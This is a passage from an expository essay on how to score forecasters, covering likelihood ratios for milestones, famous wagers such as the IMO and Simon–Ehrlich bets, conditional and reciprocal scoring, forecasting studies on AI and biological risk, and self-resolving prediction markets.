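The testing rule has the best likelihood ratios, since either outcome would clearly favor one camp. But the median person on each side would not change their estimate of catastrophe because of it, so choosing milestones by likelihood ratio alone would show only which camp better understands American regulation. An alignment solution would cut the concerned camp's median estimate of catastrophe to 2%, but both camps gave it the same 5% chance, so its arrival would not show which camp had forecast better.

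The evaluators' finding came closest to doing both jobs. Rosenberg and colleagues work through it for one pair of forecasters, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned camp, put it at 22.9%. They would be about 30 percentage points apart if the evaluators found the dangerous abilities and about 19 points apart if not, because Yael would worry less. Weighting these gaps by a 22% chance of the finding, a compromise between the pair's own probabilities, gives an expected gap about one point smaller than the current one. The reduction is about 5% on the log scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use for disagreement. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, so finding the abilities would favor Yael by 2.1 to 1, and not finding them would favor Blake by 1.2 to 1.

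The effect is so small partly because much of the disagreement was about the years after 2030, and milestones in 2030 can do little to separate views that diverge mainly after that. Both camps gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned camp and 2450 in the skeptical camp.

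Forecasters may also organize the problem so differently that one side's milestones seem irrelevant to the other. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, suggests assigning one's own probabilities to the other person's list of steps. This at least gives two sets of probabilities for the same events.

### The Olympiad wager

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, disagreed about how suddenly AI would progress and looked for a near-term event they would bet on differently. They chose an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, according to the description of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a public betting question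 based on their exchange.

If we treat the limits as forecasts, a gold medal would favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, or one bit of evidence. No gold medal would favor Christiano by 92/84, or about 1.1 to 1. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's post setting out the terms, converted these ratios into stakes. If each began with 1,000 units of play money and Christiano risked 333 against Yudkowsky's 37, the ratio of the winner's holdings to the loser's would be 2 to 1 if Yudkowsky won and 1.08 to 1 if Christiano won.

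In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. If that counts as a win under the terms of the bet, a reader should shift toward Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1, or from an even split to 67–33. The shift is modest for such a famous bet because neither man had thought the event likely.

The size of the shift also depends on which of Christiano's statements is used. In a later comment on Manifold, Christiano says it was unclear whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year, and recalls having said "<4%" early in the conversation, before looking at real problems and medal thresholds. Using 4% would make the ratio 4 to 1. Christiano had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem. The two similar milestones had different outcomes, since the 2025 systems won gold without solving the sixth and hardest problem.

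Christiano said in advance that an AI winning a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Transformative AI here means AI with an economic effect comparable to the industrial revolution. He gave the medal an 8% chance, so the bridge equation implies that his probability would fall to 23.7% if no AI won. The wager tested the 8% forecast, but the 40% can't be scored until 2040.

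How well a milestone separates rival forecasters depends on when they made their forecasts. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2030 or 2035. By the eve of the 2025 contest, the baseline had risen so far that Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* distinguished results that would generate hype from results that would be informative. Two people forecasting that week might have agreed on how likely gold was, and then a gold medal would not have helped anyone choose between them.

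### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to make raw materials scarce, and the economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to make them cheaper. In 1980 they bet on whether the combined price of five metals, adjusted for inflation, would rise or fall by 1990. It fell, and Simon won. People have since treated the result as evidence that technology overcomes scarcity.

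The winner of the Simon-Ehrlich bet would have depended heavily on the decade. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) reports that Simon would have won the same ten-year bet from eight of the ten starting years in the 1980s but only four of the ten in the 1990s. Ehrlich was ahead in every bet begun in the 2000s, although none had run its full ten years. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill*, extended the analysis of the same bundle back to 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won a majority of the bets up to 2007, and by a wide margin. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* describes a 2024 analysis by Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, who found large price swings within decades, and each man would have won in some of them.

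These counts provide less evidence than they seem to. A bet running from 1980 to 1990 and one running from 1981 to 1991 share nine of their ten years, so eight wins from ten neighboring starting years may be little more evidence than one win. Even the series from 1900 to 2007 contains only ten decades that don't overlap.

The choice of metals mattered less. Ross Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good*, treat the wager as a financial trade in which Simon sold Ehrlich's metals short. The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022) quotes their advice that Simon should have bet on as many resources as possible, since a few can easily move against the general trend by chance. It also quotes their finding that Ehrlich would still have lost with a diversified basket. Raw material prices tend to rise and fall together with the world economy, so adding more materials to a ten-year bet removes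 only part of the luck.

Neither man published a probability, so nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio. Simon offered to bet on any raw material over any period longer than a year, which suggests he thought prices in general were very likely to fall. Kiel and colleagues' century of data counts against that confidence, even though Simon won the one bet that took place.

Ehrlich later offered Simon 15 new bets, but Simon declined them. *Truth Serum*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's newsletter Bet On It, argues that a bet is useful evidence because both sides agree beforehand that the measure counts. Milestones also need both sides' agreement beforehand, because a forecaster who chooses all of them alone can fill the list with easy wins or with events that the rival never denied.

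### Luck and shared causes

With few milestones, the worse forecaster often scores better. The table shows how often this happens when Ana gives every milestone a 60% chance, Ben gives every one 15%, the milestones are independent, and one of the two forecasters has exactly the correct probabilities.

| Number of milestones | Ben leads although Ana is right | Ana leads although Ben is right |
|---|---|---|
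| 1 | 40% | 15% |
| 5 | 9% | 16% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.6% |

Ten milestones are enough for a fairly safe judgment here only because the forecasters disagree enormously and the milestones are independent. Real milestones leading to the same event are rarely independent.

Suppose five milestones arrive and each favors Ana over Ben by 4 to 1. If they are independent, the ratios multiply to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. But suppose they are a prototype, a factory order, a safety certificate, a supply contract and a magazine cover, which all follow almost automatically from one laboratory's breakthrough. Ana gave the breakthrough a 60% chance and Ben gave it 15%. Once it has happened, both would expect all five milestones, so together they favor Ana by only 4 to 1.

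The correct ratio compares the probabilities that Ana and Ben gave to the entire set of outcomes. In practice, a scorer can get these by asking each forecaster for the probability of each milestone given the earlier ones. If Ana would say 80% and Ben 50% for each later milestone once the first has arrived, each later milestone multiplies the ratio by 1.6, and the total is 4 × 1.6⁴, or about 26 to 1. A scorer who has only the original five percentages cannot tell whether the ratio is 1,024, 26 or 4. In that case the cautious choice is to group milestones that share an obvious cause and count each group once.

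On Econlib in 2020, Caplan reported a public betting record of 21 wins and no losses, and argued that such a streak on an "immense variety of topics" is almost all signal. The variety helps because it makes a common cause for the wins less likely, but the odds matter as much as the number of wins. If Caplan gave each winning side 90% and the opponents gave it 50%, the streak favors Caplan's forecasts over theirs by more than 200,000 to 1. If the opponents gave it 85%, the ratio is about 3 to 1.

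### Checking the score at any time

People following Ana and Ben will check the score whenever a milestone resolves, and may be tempted to stop when the result suits them. An ordinary significance test is designed for one check at a sample size chosen beforehand, so checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive.

The running likelihood ratio gives some protection against being misled by repeated checking. If Ben's probabilities are the true ones, the ratio in Ana's favor after the prototype question is 4 with probability 0.15 and 0.47 with probability 0.85, which averages exactly 1. Ana's lead then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks. The guarantee requires probabilities that take account of earlier outcomes, and it holds only if Ben is exactly right, which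 no real forecaster is.

Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, ask whose score has been better on average so far, rather than whose probabilities are true. After each event they take the difference between the two scores and calculate a range for the average difference. The range is wide enough that, with 95% probability, it contains the true average at every point in the sequence. The 95% therefore holds even if an evaluator checks after every event and uses the results to decide whether to stop or continue. They also express the evidence as the money held by an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim that one forecaster is at least as good as the other. If the claim is true, the gambler's expected money never exceeds the starting stake of 1. They run one gambler in each direction and declare a difference when either gambler's money reaches 40.

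The method allows events to be dependent and forecasters' abilities to change, but it requires bounded scores. The Brier score is bounded, but the log score is bounded only where a site limits extreme forecasts, as Metaculus does. Choe and Ramdas also offer alternatives for unbounded scores. The basic version assumes that each forecast is made just before its event. Milestone forecasts made years ahead overlap, with some still open when others resolve, so they require Choe and Ramdas's extension for lagged forecasts.

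Choe and Ramdas's method for comparing forecasters makes few assumptions, so it needs a lot of data. They used it to compare the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 major-league baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The betting odds scored better on average, but the range for the difference in average scores excluded zero only after about 10,000 games. Two forecasters of 2050 might differ much more than these two did, but with perhaps twenty milestones to compare them on, the range would rarely exclude zero. For now a reader has to use the likelihood ratio, which requires stronger assumptions, or ask the same forecasters far more questions.

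## How can conditional forecasts be scored?

Scoring Ben's prototype forecast doesn't test his 70% chance of the device given a prototype, which needs a different procedure. If the prototype arrives, the scorer treats the 70% as an ordinary forecast and scores it when the device question resolves. If the prototype doesn't arrive, the scorer cancels the forecast and Ben's score doesn't change.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets of this kind in the 1930s to define conditional probability. Suppose Ben pays 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the device goes on sale within the 16 years, and the seller refunds the 70 cents if no prototype arrives. If Ben thinks this price is fair, then Ben's probability of the device given the prototype is 70%. The price must also fit Ben's other probabilities, because two ordinary bets together pay the same as the ticket. One pays $1 if the prototype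 and the device both arrive, and the other pays 70 cents if the prototype doesn't. Ben gives those outcomes probabilities of 10.5% and 85%, so the bets are worth 10.5 and 59.5 cents, or 70 cents in total. If Ben put any other price on the called-off bet, a trader could buy the cheaper version from Ben, sell Ben the more expensive one, and profit whatever happened.

Cancelling a forecast when its condition fails keeps the Brier score proper. Cancellation multiplies the expected penalty by the probability of the condition, which the forecaster's report can't change, so an honest report still minimizes it. Scoring only the resolved cases does no harm here, though it misled scorers of date forecasts, because forecasters know beforehand that only cases where the condition comes true will count, and their probabilities are about exactly those cases. The scorer still has to wait for the main question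 to resolve in every case where the condition came true.

A called-off score gives forecasters very little incentive to be careful. Suppose the condition has a 5% chance, and a forecaster who believes 10% reports 30%. The misreport loses them an average of 0.2², or 0.04, if the condition comes true, so the expected loss is only 0.002. On an ordinary question, they would lose the same amount by reporting 14.5% instead of 10%, and few people would spend an afternoon on research to avoid so small a loss.

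A scorer could multiply the penalty by 20 to make up for the condition's 5% chance of coming true. The score stays proper if the multiplier is based on someone else's estimate of that chance, but the forecaster's whole result depends on a few rare events. Asking about many conditions works better, since about five in 100 should come true. More likely conditions would also help, though the bridge equation limits how much a likely condition can raise a small probability.

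### "Given that" and "because"

A called-off score rewards accurate forecasts of how likely the device is, given that a prototype arrives. But policymakers usually want to know how much likelier their own actions would make an event. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this distinction with mask mandates in the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that mandates save lives may still correctly predict more US deaths if the government mandates masks than if it doesn't. The difference between those two forecasts therefore doesn't measure the effect of the mandate.

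An example with invented figures shows how large the error can be. Suppose a bad wave and a mild wave are equally likely. Without a mandate, the bad wave kills 400,000 people and the mild one kills 100,000. A mandate cuts deaths by a tenth in either case. The government imposes a mandate in 80% of bad waves and 20% of mild ones.

| What forecasters compare | With the mandate | Comparison | Apparent effect |
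|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths given a mandate, and given none | 306,000 | 160,000 | 146,000 more deaths |
| Deaths if a mandate starts today, and the plain forecast | 225,000 | 233,000 | 8,000 fewer |
| Deaths if a mandate starts today, and if there is none | 225,000 | 250,000 | 25,000 fewer |

The first row contains the correct conditional forecasts, so a called-off score would reward them. The true effect is in the last row.

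The same problem affects conditional prediction markets, in which traders buy shares in an outcome and get their money back if the condition fails. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using such markets to choose government policies, a system he calls futarchy. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay against the idea, uses the example of vitamin D. People with high levels of the vitamin die less often, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Even a trader who thinks the vitamin does nothing should therefore pay less for a bet that someone will die if the bet counts only when that person has a high level. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that, in the mask case, officials could mistake an accurate market for evidence that mandates cause deaths.

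Karger, Monrad and colleagues answer the objection by asking what would happen if the government adopted the policy immediately, with everything else the same in the short run. Forecasters then needn't consider what kind of crisis would lead to the policy. The policy has to start at once, because a mandate a year away would make forecasters average over every state the pandemic might be in by then. Their basic version compares this answer with a plain forecast, which already includes some chance of a mandate, so the second row of the table understates the effect. As an alternative, they suggest also asking for a forecast that assumes no immediate mandate.

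This wording makes called-off scoring nearly useless. Governments seldom adopt a policy on the day somebody asks about it, and a government that did would probably be reacting to a bad wave. Karger, Monrad and colleagues therefore use reciprocal scoring, which scores these answers against other forecasters' answers.

Supporters of conditional markets also reply that chance could make some of the decisions. If a coin toss decides whether there is a mandate, the mandate is not evidence of how bad the wave is, and the conditional forecasts match the last row of the table. Officials could announce that a lottery will decide a few cases and that the markets on all the others will be cancelled. But if the lottery decides one case in 20, traders' rewards are as tiny as they were under the 5% condition. Officials might accept a lottery for small grants to clinics, but they are unlikely to accept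 one for masks in a pandemic. A lottery also can't settle a condition that nobody decides, such as whether an AI system reaches some level of ability.

For choosing between forecasters, the "given that" number is good enough, and it has the advantage that the world can eventually check it.

### Did the forecaster move as promised?

Ben's 70% is for a device within 16 years, so the called-off score may be many years away even after the prototype arrives. If Ben had given a whole distribution of dates for the device given the prototype, scoring it with the censored log score could start as soon as the prototype appeared. A faster check is to ask Ben for a new forecast as soon as the prototype arrives and compare it with the 70%.

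Suppose the prototype arrives in the second year and Ben raises the probability of the device from 27.5% to 45%, about two fifths of the increase Ben's conditional forecast implied. Ben may have been inconsistent, because it is easy to write down a dramatic number for an imagined world without believing it. Or Ben may have learned something else in the meantime, for instance that a regulator had banned a key material, in which case 45% could be exactly right.

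One shortfall can't show whether Ben exaggerated the effect of a prototype or other news lowered the forecast, but a long record can. Ben couldn't know in advance whether the other news would be good or bad for the device, so Ben should have expected to forecast 70% after a prototype. Over many unrelated conditions, the gaps between promised and actual forecasts should average about zero. If Ben's forecast moves much less than promised on most of twenty conditions, Ben's conditional forecasts are exaggerated. Twenty forecasters moving less than promised on a single condition is much weaker evidence, because they have all read the same news.

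Asking for the conditional forecast again shortly before the condition resolves also helps. If Ben has already lowered the 70% to 45% by then, other news explains the change. If he still says 70% the week before the prototype and 45% the week after, inconsistency is the more likely explanation. The prototype could also have technically met the condition but been disappointing, for example by working once at enormous cost. That would only partly justify the drop, because the original 70% should have accounted for disappointing prototypes.

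Scorers shouldn't reward forecasters for sticking to their earlier conditional forecasts, though. Ben could get a perfect score by repeating 70% and ignoring the ban. The check tests whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other, but consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong.

### The AI and biological risk study

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, collected conditional forecasts about AI and biological weapons, and one of the conditions came true almost immediately. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Among the experts, 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Respondents gave the probability that humans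 would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, first with no condition and then under thirteen scenarios for what large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could do by the first quarter of 2026.

The median expert put the unconditional risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of problems about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against users bypassing their safety rules and the law required DNA-synthesis firms to screen customers and orders.

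Under the bridge equation, anyone who held both median forecasts could have given the virology result at most a 20% chance of arriving by early 2026, since 1.5% × 20% already makes up the whole 0.3%. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected the result after 2030.

They gave these answers between December 2024 and February 2025, TIME reported. Seth Donoughe, a scientist at the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio and a co-author of the study, was meanwhile giving AI systems the same test. The results, published in April 2025, showed that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

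Most of the respondents were wrong about the date by five years or more. This counts against their judgment of how fast AI improves, but it doesn't test the 1.5% forecast, because an expert could misjudge AI progress badly and still know how much an AI virologist would help a terrorist.

Since the condition came true, a called-off score will apply to the 1.5% forecast at the end of 2028, but it will provide very little evidence about the forecast's accuracy. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, the outcome will favor a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 1.01 to 1. At that rate, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic to build a lead of 10 to 1. An epidemic would favor the 1.5% forecast by 5 to 1.

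TIME ran the story under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely". The survey doesn't quite support that, because the fivefold rise is conditional on the virology result. Respondents who thought that result was years away may have assumed that, if it came by early 2026, AI would also have advanced quickly in many other ways. Part of the rise to 1.5% could reflect that broader progress rather than the virology result itself. The wording may have led some respondents to consider only the direct effect, but we can't tell from the medians how many did.

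Forecasters who follow their own conditional forecasts should now be near 1.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to check whether they had updated as they said they would. Anyone still at 0.3% would need other new evidence to justify staying there, and a laboratory trial may since have provided it.

### A trial that moved forecasters a little

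Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week experiment in mid-2025 with 153 novices. All of them had internet access, and a randomly chosen group also had AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was how many completed three laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, taken before the results were known. The median forecasts were that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with AI would succeed. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people and four people.

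An expert could reasonably stop short of 1.5% after this trial, because models that had matched virologists on a written test didn't measurably help beginners in the lab. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the report of the trial, stresses this gap between benchmarks and practical use. It also says that the tasks were harder for novices than pilot tests had suggested, which left the trial with little power to detect a difference, and that its results may not suit estimates of the worst case. Newer models have appeared since. The trial therefore doesn't justify confidence that AI adds no risk.

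Parry and colleagues also collected committed updates. They asked forecasters for the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and what that risk would be under different trial results. For an imagined repeat with 2026 models, the median risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the real results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

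Most of those who changed their forecasts moved in the direction their own conditional answers implied, since the trial showed less help from AI than they had expected. The 30 who didn't change theirs are harder to interpret, because some had presumably expected a poor result or thought the trial barely relevant, and so had no reason to move. The published summary gives the directions of the moves but doesn't compare each person's new forecast with the one they had committed to, so readers can't distinguish these people from those who ignored their own earlier answers. Respondents also saw one another's forecasts before answering again, and some of the convergence in their answers may have been deference to the group.

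The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked AI models similar questions, because they are easier to test for consistency. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four leading models forecast the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. In September 2026, their median forecast was a 0.47% chance of such a catastrophe by the end of 2030. Their median forecast for the top AI model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary measure of AI ability, on March 10, 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, their forecast of the risk rose by a factor of 1.42.

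In March, a researcher could give one of those models only the actual score, then give it the score and six months of news. The difference between the two answers would be the effect of the news, which nobody can isolate in a human forecaster who has lived through those months. The researcher would have to use the September models, because the dashboard always uses the highest-scoring models and may have replaced them by then.

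## Can forecasters be scored with no outcome at all?

Some questions never get an answer, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted. Others get one decades too late. In either case, a scorer can score a forecast against a *reference forecast*, another forecast used in place of the missing outcome. It may come from a rival team, the last trader in a market, or a crowd some years later. The method works only if forecasters do best by reporting their real beliefs and the reference is close to the truth.

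### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for questions of this kind. The organizer

1. recruits forecasters with strong records on questions that have already resolved;
2. splits them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other, though members of the same team share research and argue freely;
3. asks everyone the same question and takes the median answer of each team;
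4. pays each forecaster more the closer their answer is to the other team's median, with a penalty that grows as the square of the distance.

To earn the money, a forecaster must predict what a group of capable strangers will conclude, and the best way to do that may be to research the question properly.

Rewarding forecasters for agreeing can also reward lazy answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, who win a prize only if their answers all match. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Any answer that all three give, even 0, is an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing their own answer alone. To rule out the lazy answers, the researchers assume that one person always does the serious modeling, that the other two know this, that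 the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone who does the modeling will reach the same answer. The other two can then win only by doing the modeling as well.

That argument depends on the all-or-nothing prize. Under the rule in step 4, one conscientious person can't move the median of a twelve-person team, so forecasters have to believe that most of the other team is working hard. That seems reasonable for people chosen for their past accuracy, but it is a stronger assumption.

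Karger, Monrad and colleagues also give a model in which forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about the prize. Each has a private estimate that is right on average, and each does best by reporting it. But the model assumes that they share no information beforehand. Suppose instead that everyone has seen a published estimate of 100 million, and each also has private research that is just as reliable. If one person's research suggests 500 million, their honest answer is 300 million. The others haven't seen that research, so this person expects their answers to be closer to 100 million. If everyone cares only about matching the others, they all report 100 million. If everyone cares equally about matching and truth, this person reports about 233 million. The payment rule therefore pulls forecasts toward whatever is common knowledge.

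Large teams that share information weaken the incentive to ignore obscure evidence. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a forecaster who has read it should use it. Two friends on opposite teams could still cheat by agreeing on their answers. To counter this, the researchers suggest keeping team membership secret or using more than two teams.

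### How it did in practice

In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible forecasts. Participants forecast ten quantities for June 30, including new COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, the second competed for the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery for those prizes regardless of their answers.

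| Group | People | Median error of central forecasts | Median error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for closeness to the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecaster panel | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Errors are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, and lower is better. On central forecasts, people paid for closeness to the panel did about as well as people paid for accuracy (p = 0.40) and better than the lottery group (p = 0.001). On all five percentiles together, the closeness group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (p = 0.03).

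This is good evidence that a reference forecast can motivate people, but it doesn't cover two teams forecasting 2050. The superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes on outcomes less than four weeks away, so they had a strong incentive to predict those outcomes correctly. With a 2050 question, each team's only reference is the other team's forecast.

The second study was closer to that case. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters spent two weeks estimating US deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then under 13 measures (eleven single policies, such as a mask mandate, and two bundles). They earned bonuses only for estimates close to the other team's. The teams ranked the measures in much the same order, and their estimates of the lives each would save in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported their view that bans on large gatherings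 and contact tracing did relatively little, but found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the best single policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes deviated from them, by about 15% on average.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would use peers' judgments more widely, to score which questions are worth asking and which explanations are insightful.

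### Proxy scores and the truth serum

Proxy scoring rules, which Jens Witkowski and three colleagues set out in 2017, replace the outcome in a proper scoring rule with an estimate of the event's probability, such as an average of many people's forecasts. With the Brier score, the penalty becomes (*p* − *r*)², where *r* is the proxy. If forecasters expect *r* to equal their own belief on average, they still minimize their expected penalty by reporting that belief. A good proxy can be fairer than the outcome. Suppose an event's true probability is 30%, and two people say 30% and 40%. If they are scored on the outcome, the worse forecaster wins whenever the event happens, which is 30% of the time. If they are scored on a proxy, the better forecaster always wins when the proxy is exactly 30%, but always loses when it is 45%.

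The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, scores answers without a trusted reference. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 65% of a group say that a certain city is its state's capital and 35% say it isn't, while people on average predicted 75% and 25%. "It isn't" earns ln(0.35/0.25), or 0.34, and "it is" earns ln(0.65/0.75), or −0.14. People who know that a popular belief is false usually know that it is popular, while people who hold it may not realize that anybody disagrees. The theory requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues cite evidence that the method makes answers to online surveys more honest, but that doesn't show that it would improve forecasts about 2050.

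### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market that never needs an outcome. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees every earlier forecast, takes account of what they know themselves, and reports a new probability. After each report the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody can tell who will be last. The last trader's forecast, *r*, then replaces the outcome. A trader who moved the market from *a* to *b* receives

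*r* ln(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)).

A trader's score is the improvement in log score over the previous forecast, averaged over "yes" and "no" using the final trader's probabilities. Statisticians call the underlying quantity cross-entropy. Someone who moves the forecast from 20% to 30% gains 0.08 if the final trader says 40%, and loses 0.05 if the final trader says 15%. The final few traders get a flat fee because too few traders come after them to judge their forecasts.

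The last trader knows everything that earlier traders reported, and more. A trader who has reported honestly should therefore expect the last forecast to equal their own on average. If they expected new information to raise the last forecast, they should already have raised their own.

Rewarding people only for agreeing does not achieve this. Two forecasts that agree at 95% earn a better log score than two that agree at 60%, so a trader whose report later traders can see may exaggerate to make them more certain. A trader whose report is hidden will instead hedge toward what everyone already knew, as in the pandemic example. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that both distortions shrink as more traders with independent information come between the trader and the reference.

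The number of traders needed depends on how much each one knows. In the simplest case, every trader receives one private hint. By the formula Srinivasan and colleagues prove, 45 later traders are then enough to keep the distortion under one percentage point if hints are right 70% of the time, 149 if they are right 60% of the time, and 461 if they are right 55% of the time. Hints about 2050 are probably right closer to 55% of the time than 70%.

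The proof also assumes that traders are rational, don't mind risk, start from the same assumptions, and have hints that are independent given the true answer. There are other equilibria, such as everyone repeating the previous forecast, though this one pays nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment and call empirical tests the most important next step.

### Scoring against later forecasts

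A simpler method is to let time pass and ask a crowd again. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scores AI systems on questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets. Until a question resolves, the 2024 design scores each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's forecast of the day before, and updates the score nightly. Once the question resolves, the outcome replaces the crowd's forecast. The justification is that crowd forecasts approach the truth as the resolution date nears, so it gives little support for using the method on a question 24 years from resolving.

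This rule rewards copying. If the crowd gives a 2050 event 30% today and 30% next month, someone who copies it gets a perfect score, while someone who says 60% for good reasons is penalized 0.09 every night until the crowd agrees. AI systems have copied the crowd. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that when the prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 included the crowd's forecast, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the crowd's and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

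Subtracting the crowd's penalty from a forecaster's removes the reward for copying the crowd. ForecastBench now does this for resolved market questions, using a formula from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). On that measure, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, had done significantly worse than the market price by August 2026, and none had reliably beaten it. The median superforecast and an AI system called Cassi came closest. The comparison is a little harsh on the forecasters because it uses a market price ten days newer than the one in their prompts, and the newer price is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 rather than 0.084).

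Waiting years rather than a day gives the crowd time to learn. Suppose that after six years without the device, a crowd gives it a 70% chance of going on sale within 20 years of the original forecasts. Ana's 86% gets a penalty of 0.03 and Ben's 33% gets 0.14, so this score favors Ana, while the censored score for the same six years favored Ben. The two scores can differ because the crowd may know of progress on a prototype, whereas the censored score uses only the fact that the device isn't on sale yet.

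*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes settling long questions periodically, as futures markets do. A futures exchange credits or debits each day's price change, and traders can sell their positions whenever they like. Someone who paid 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an event happens by 2050 would be 5 cents ahead when the price reached 35. This helps with forecasters who don't expect to be around for the result. But the price of a wheat future has to meet the price of actual wheat on the delivery date, and traders who know this keep it close to the price they expect wheat to have then. A 2050 ticket has no such anchor for decades, and a trader who is right could lose money for years. The paper would add scoring against other forecasters as an "artificial anchor", whose quality would depend on how good those forecasters are.

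### Testing a forecaster's own revisions

The reasoning that explains why forecasters report honestly in a self-resolving market also gives a test that needs no peers. If Ben gives the device 30% and expects to say 40% next year, he should say 40% now. An honest forecast therefore shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Someone who raises a forecast slightly every month for ten months was probably too slow to react to the early news.

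In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test that also detects forecasters whose forecasts move too much. The uncertainty of a forecast *p* is defined as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared revisions. If a forecaster responds correctly to news, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This holds for each revision because the next forecast, *p*′, must average *p*. The average of (*p*′ − *p*)² is therefore the average of *p*′² minus *p*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) minus the average of *p*′(1 − *p*′).

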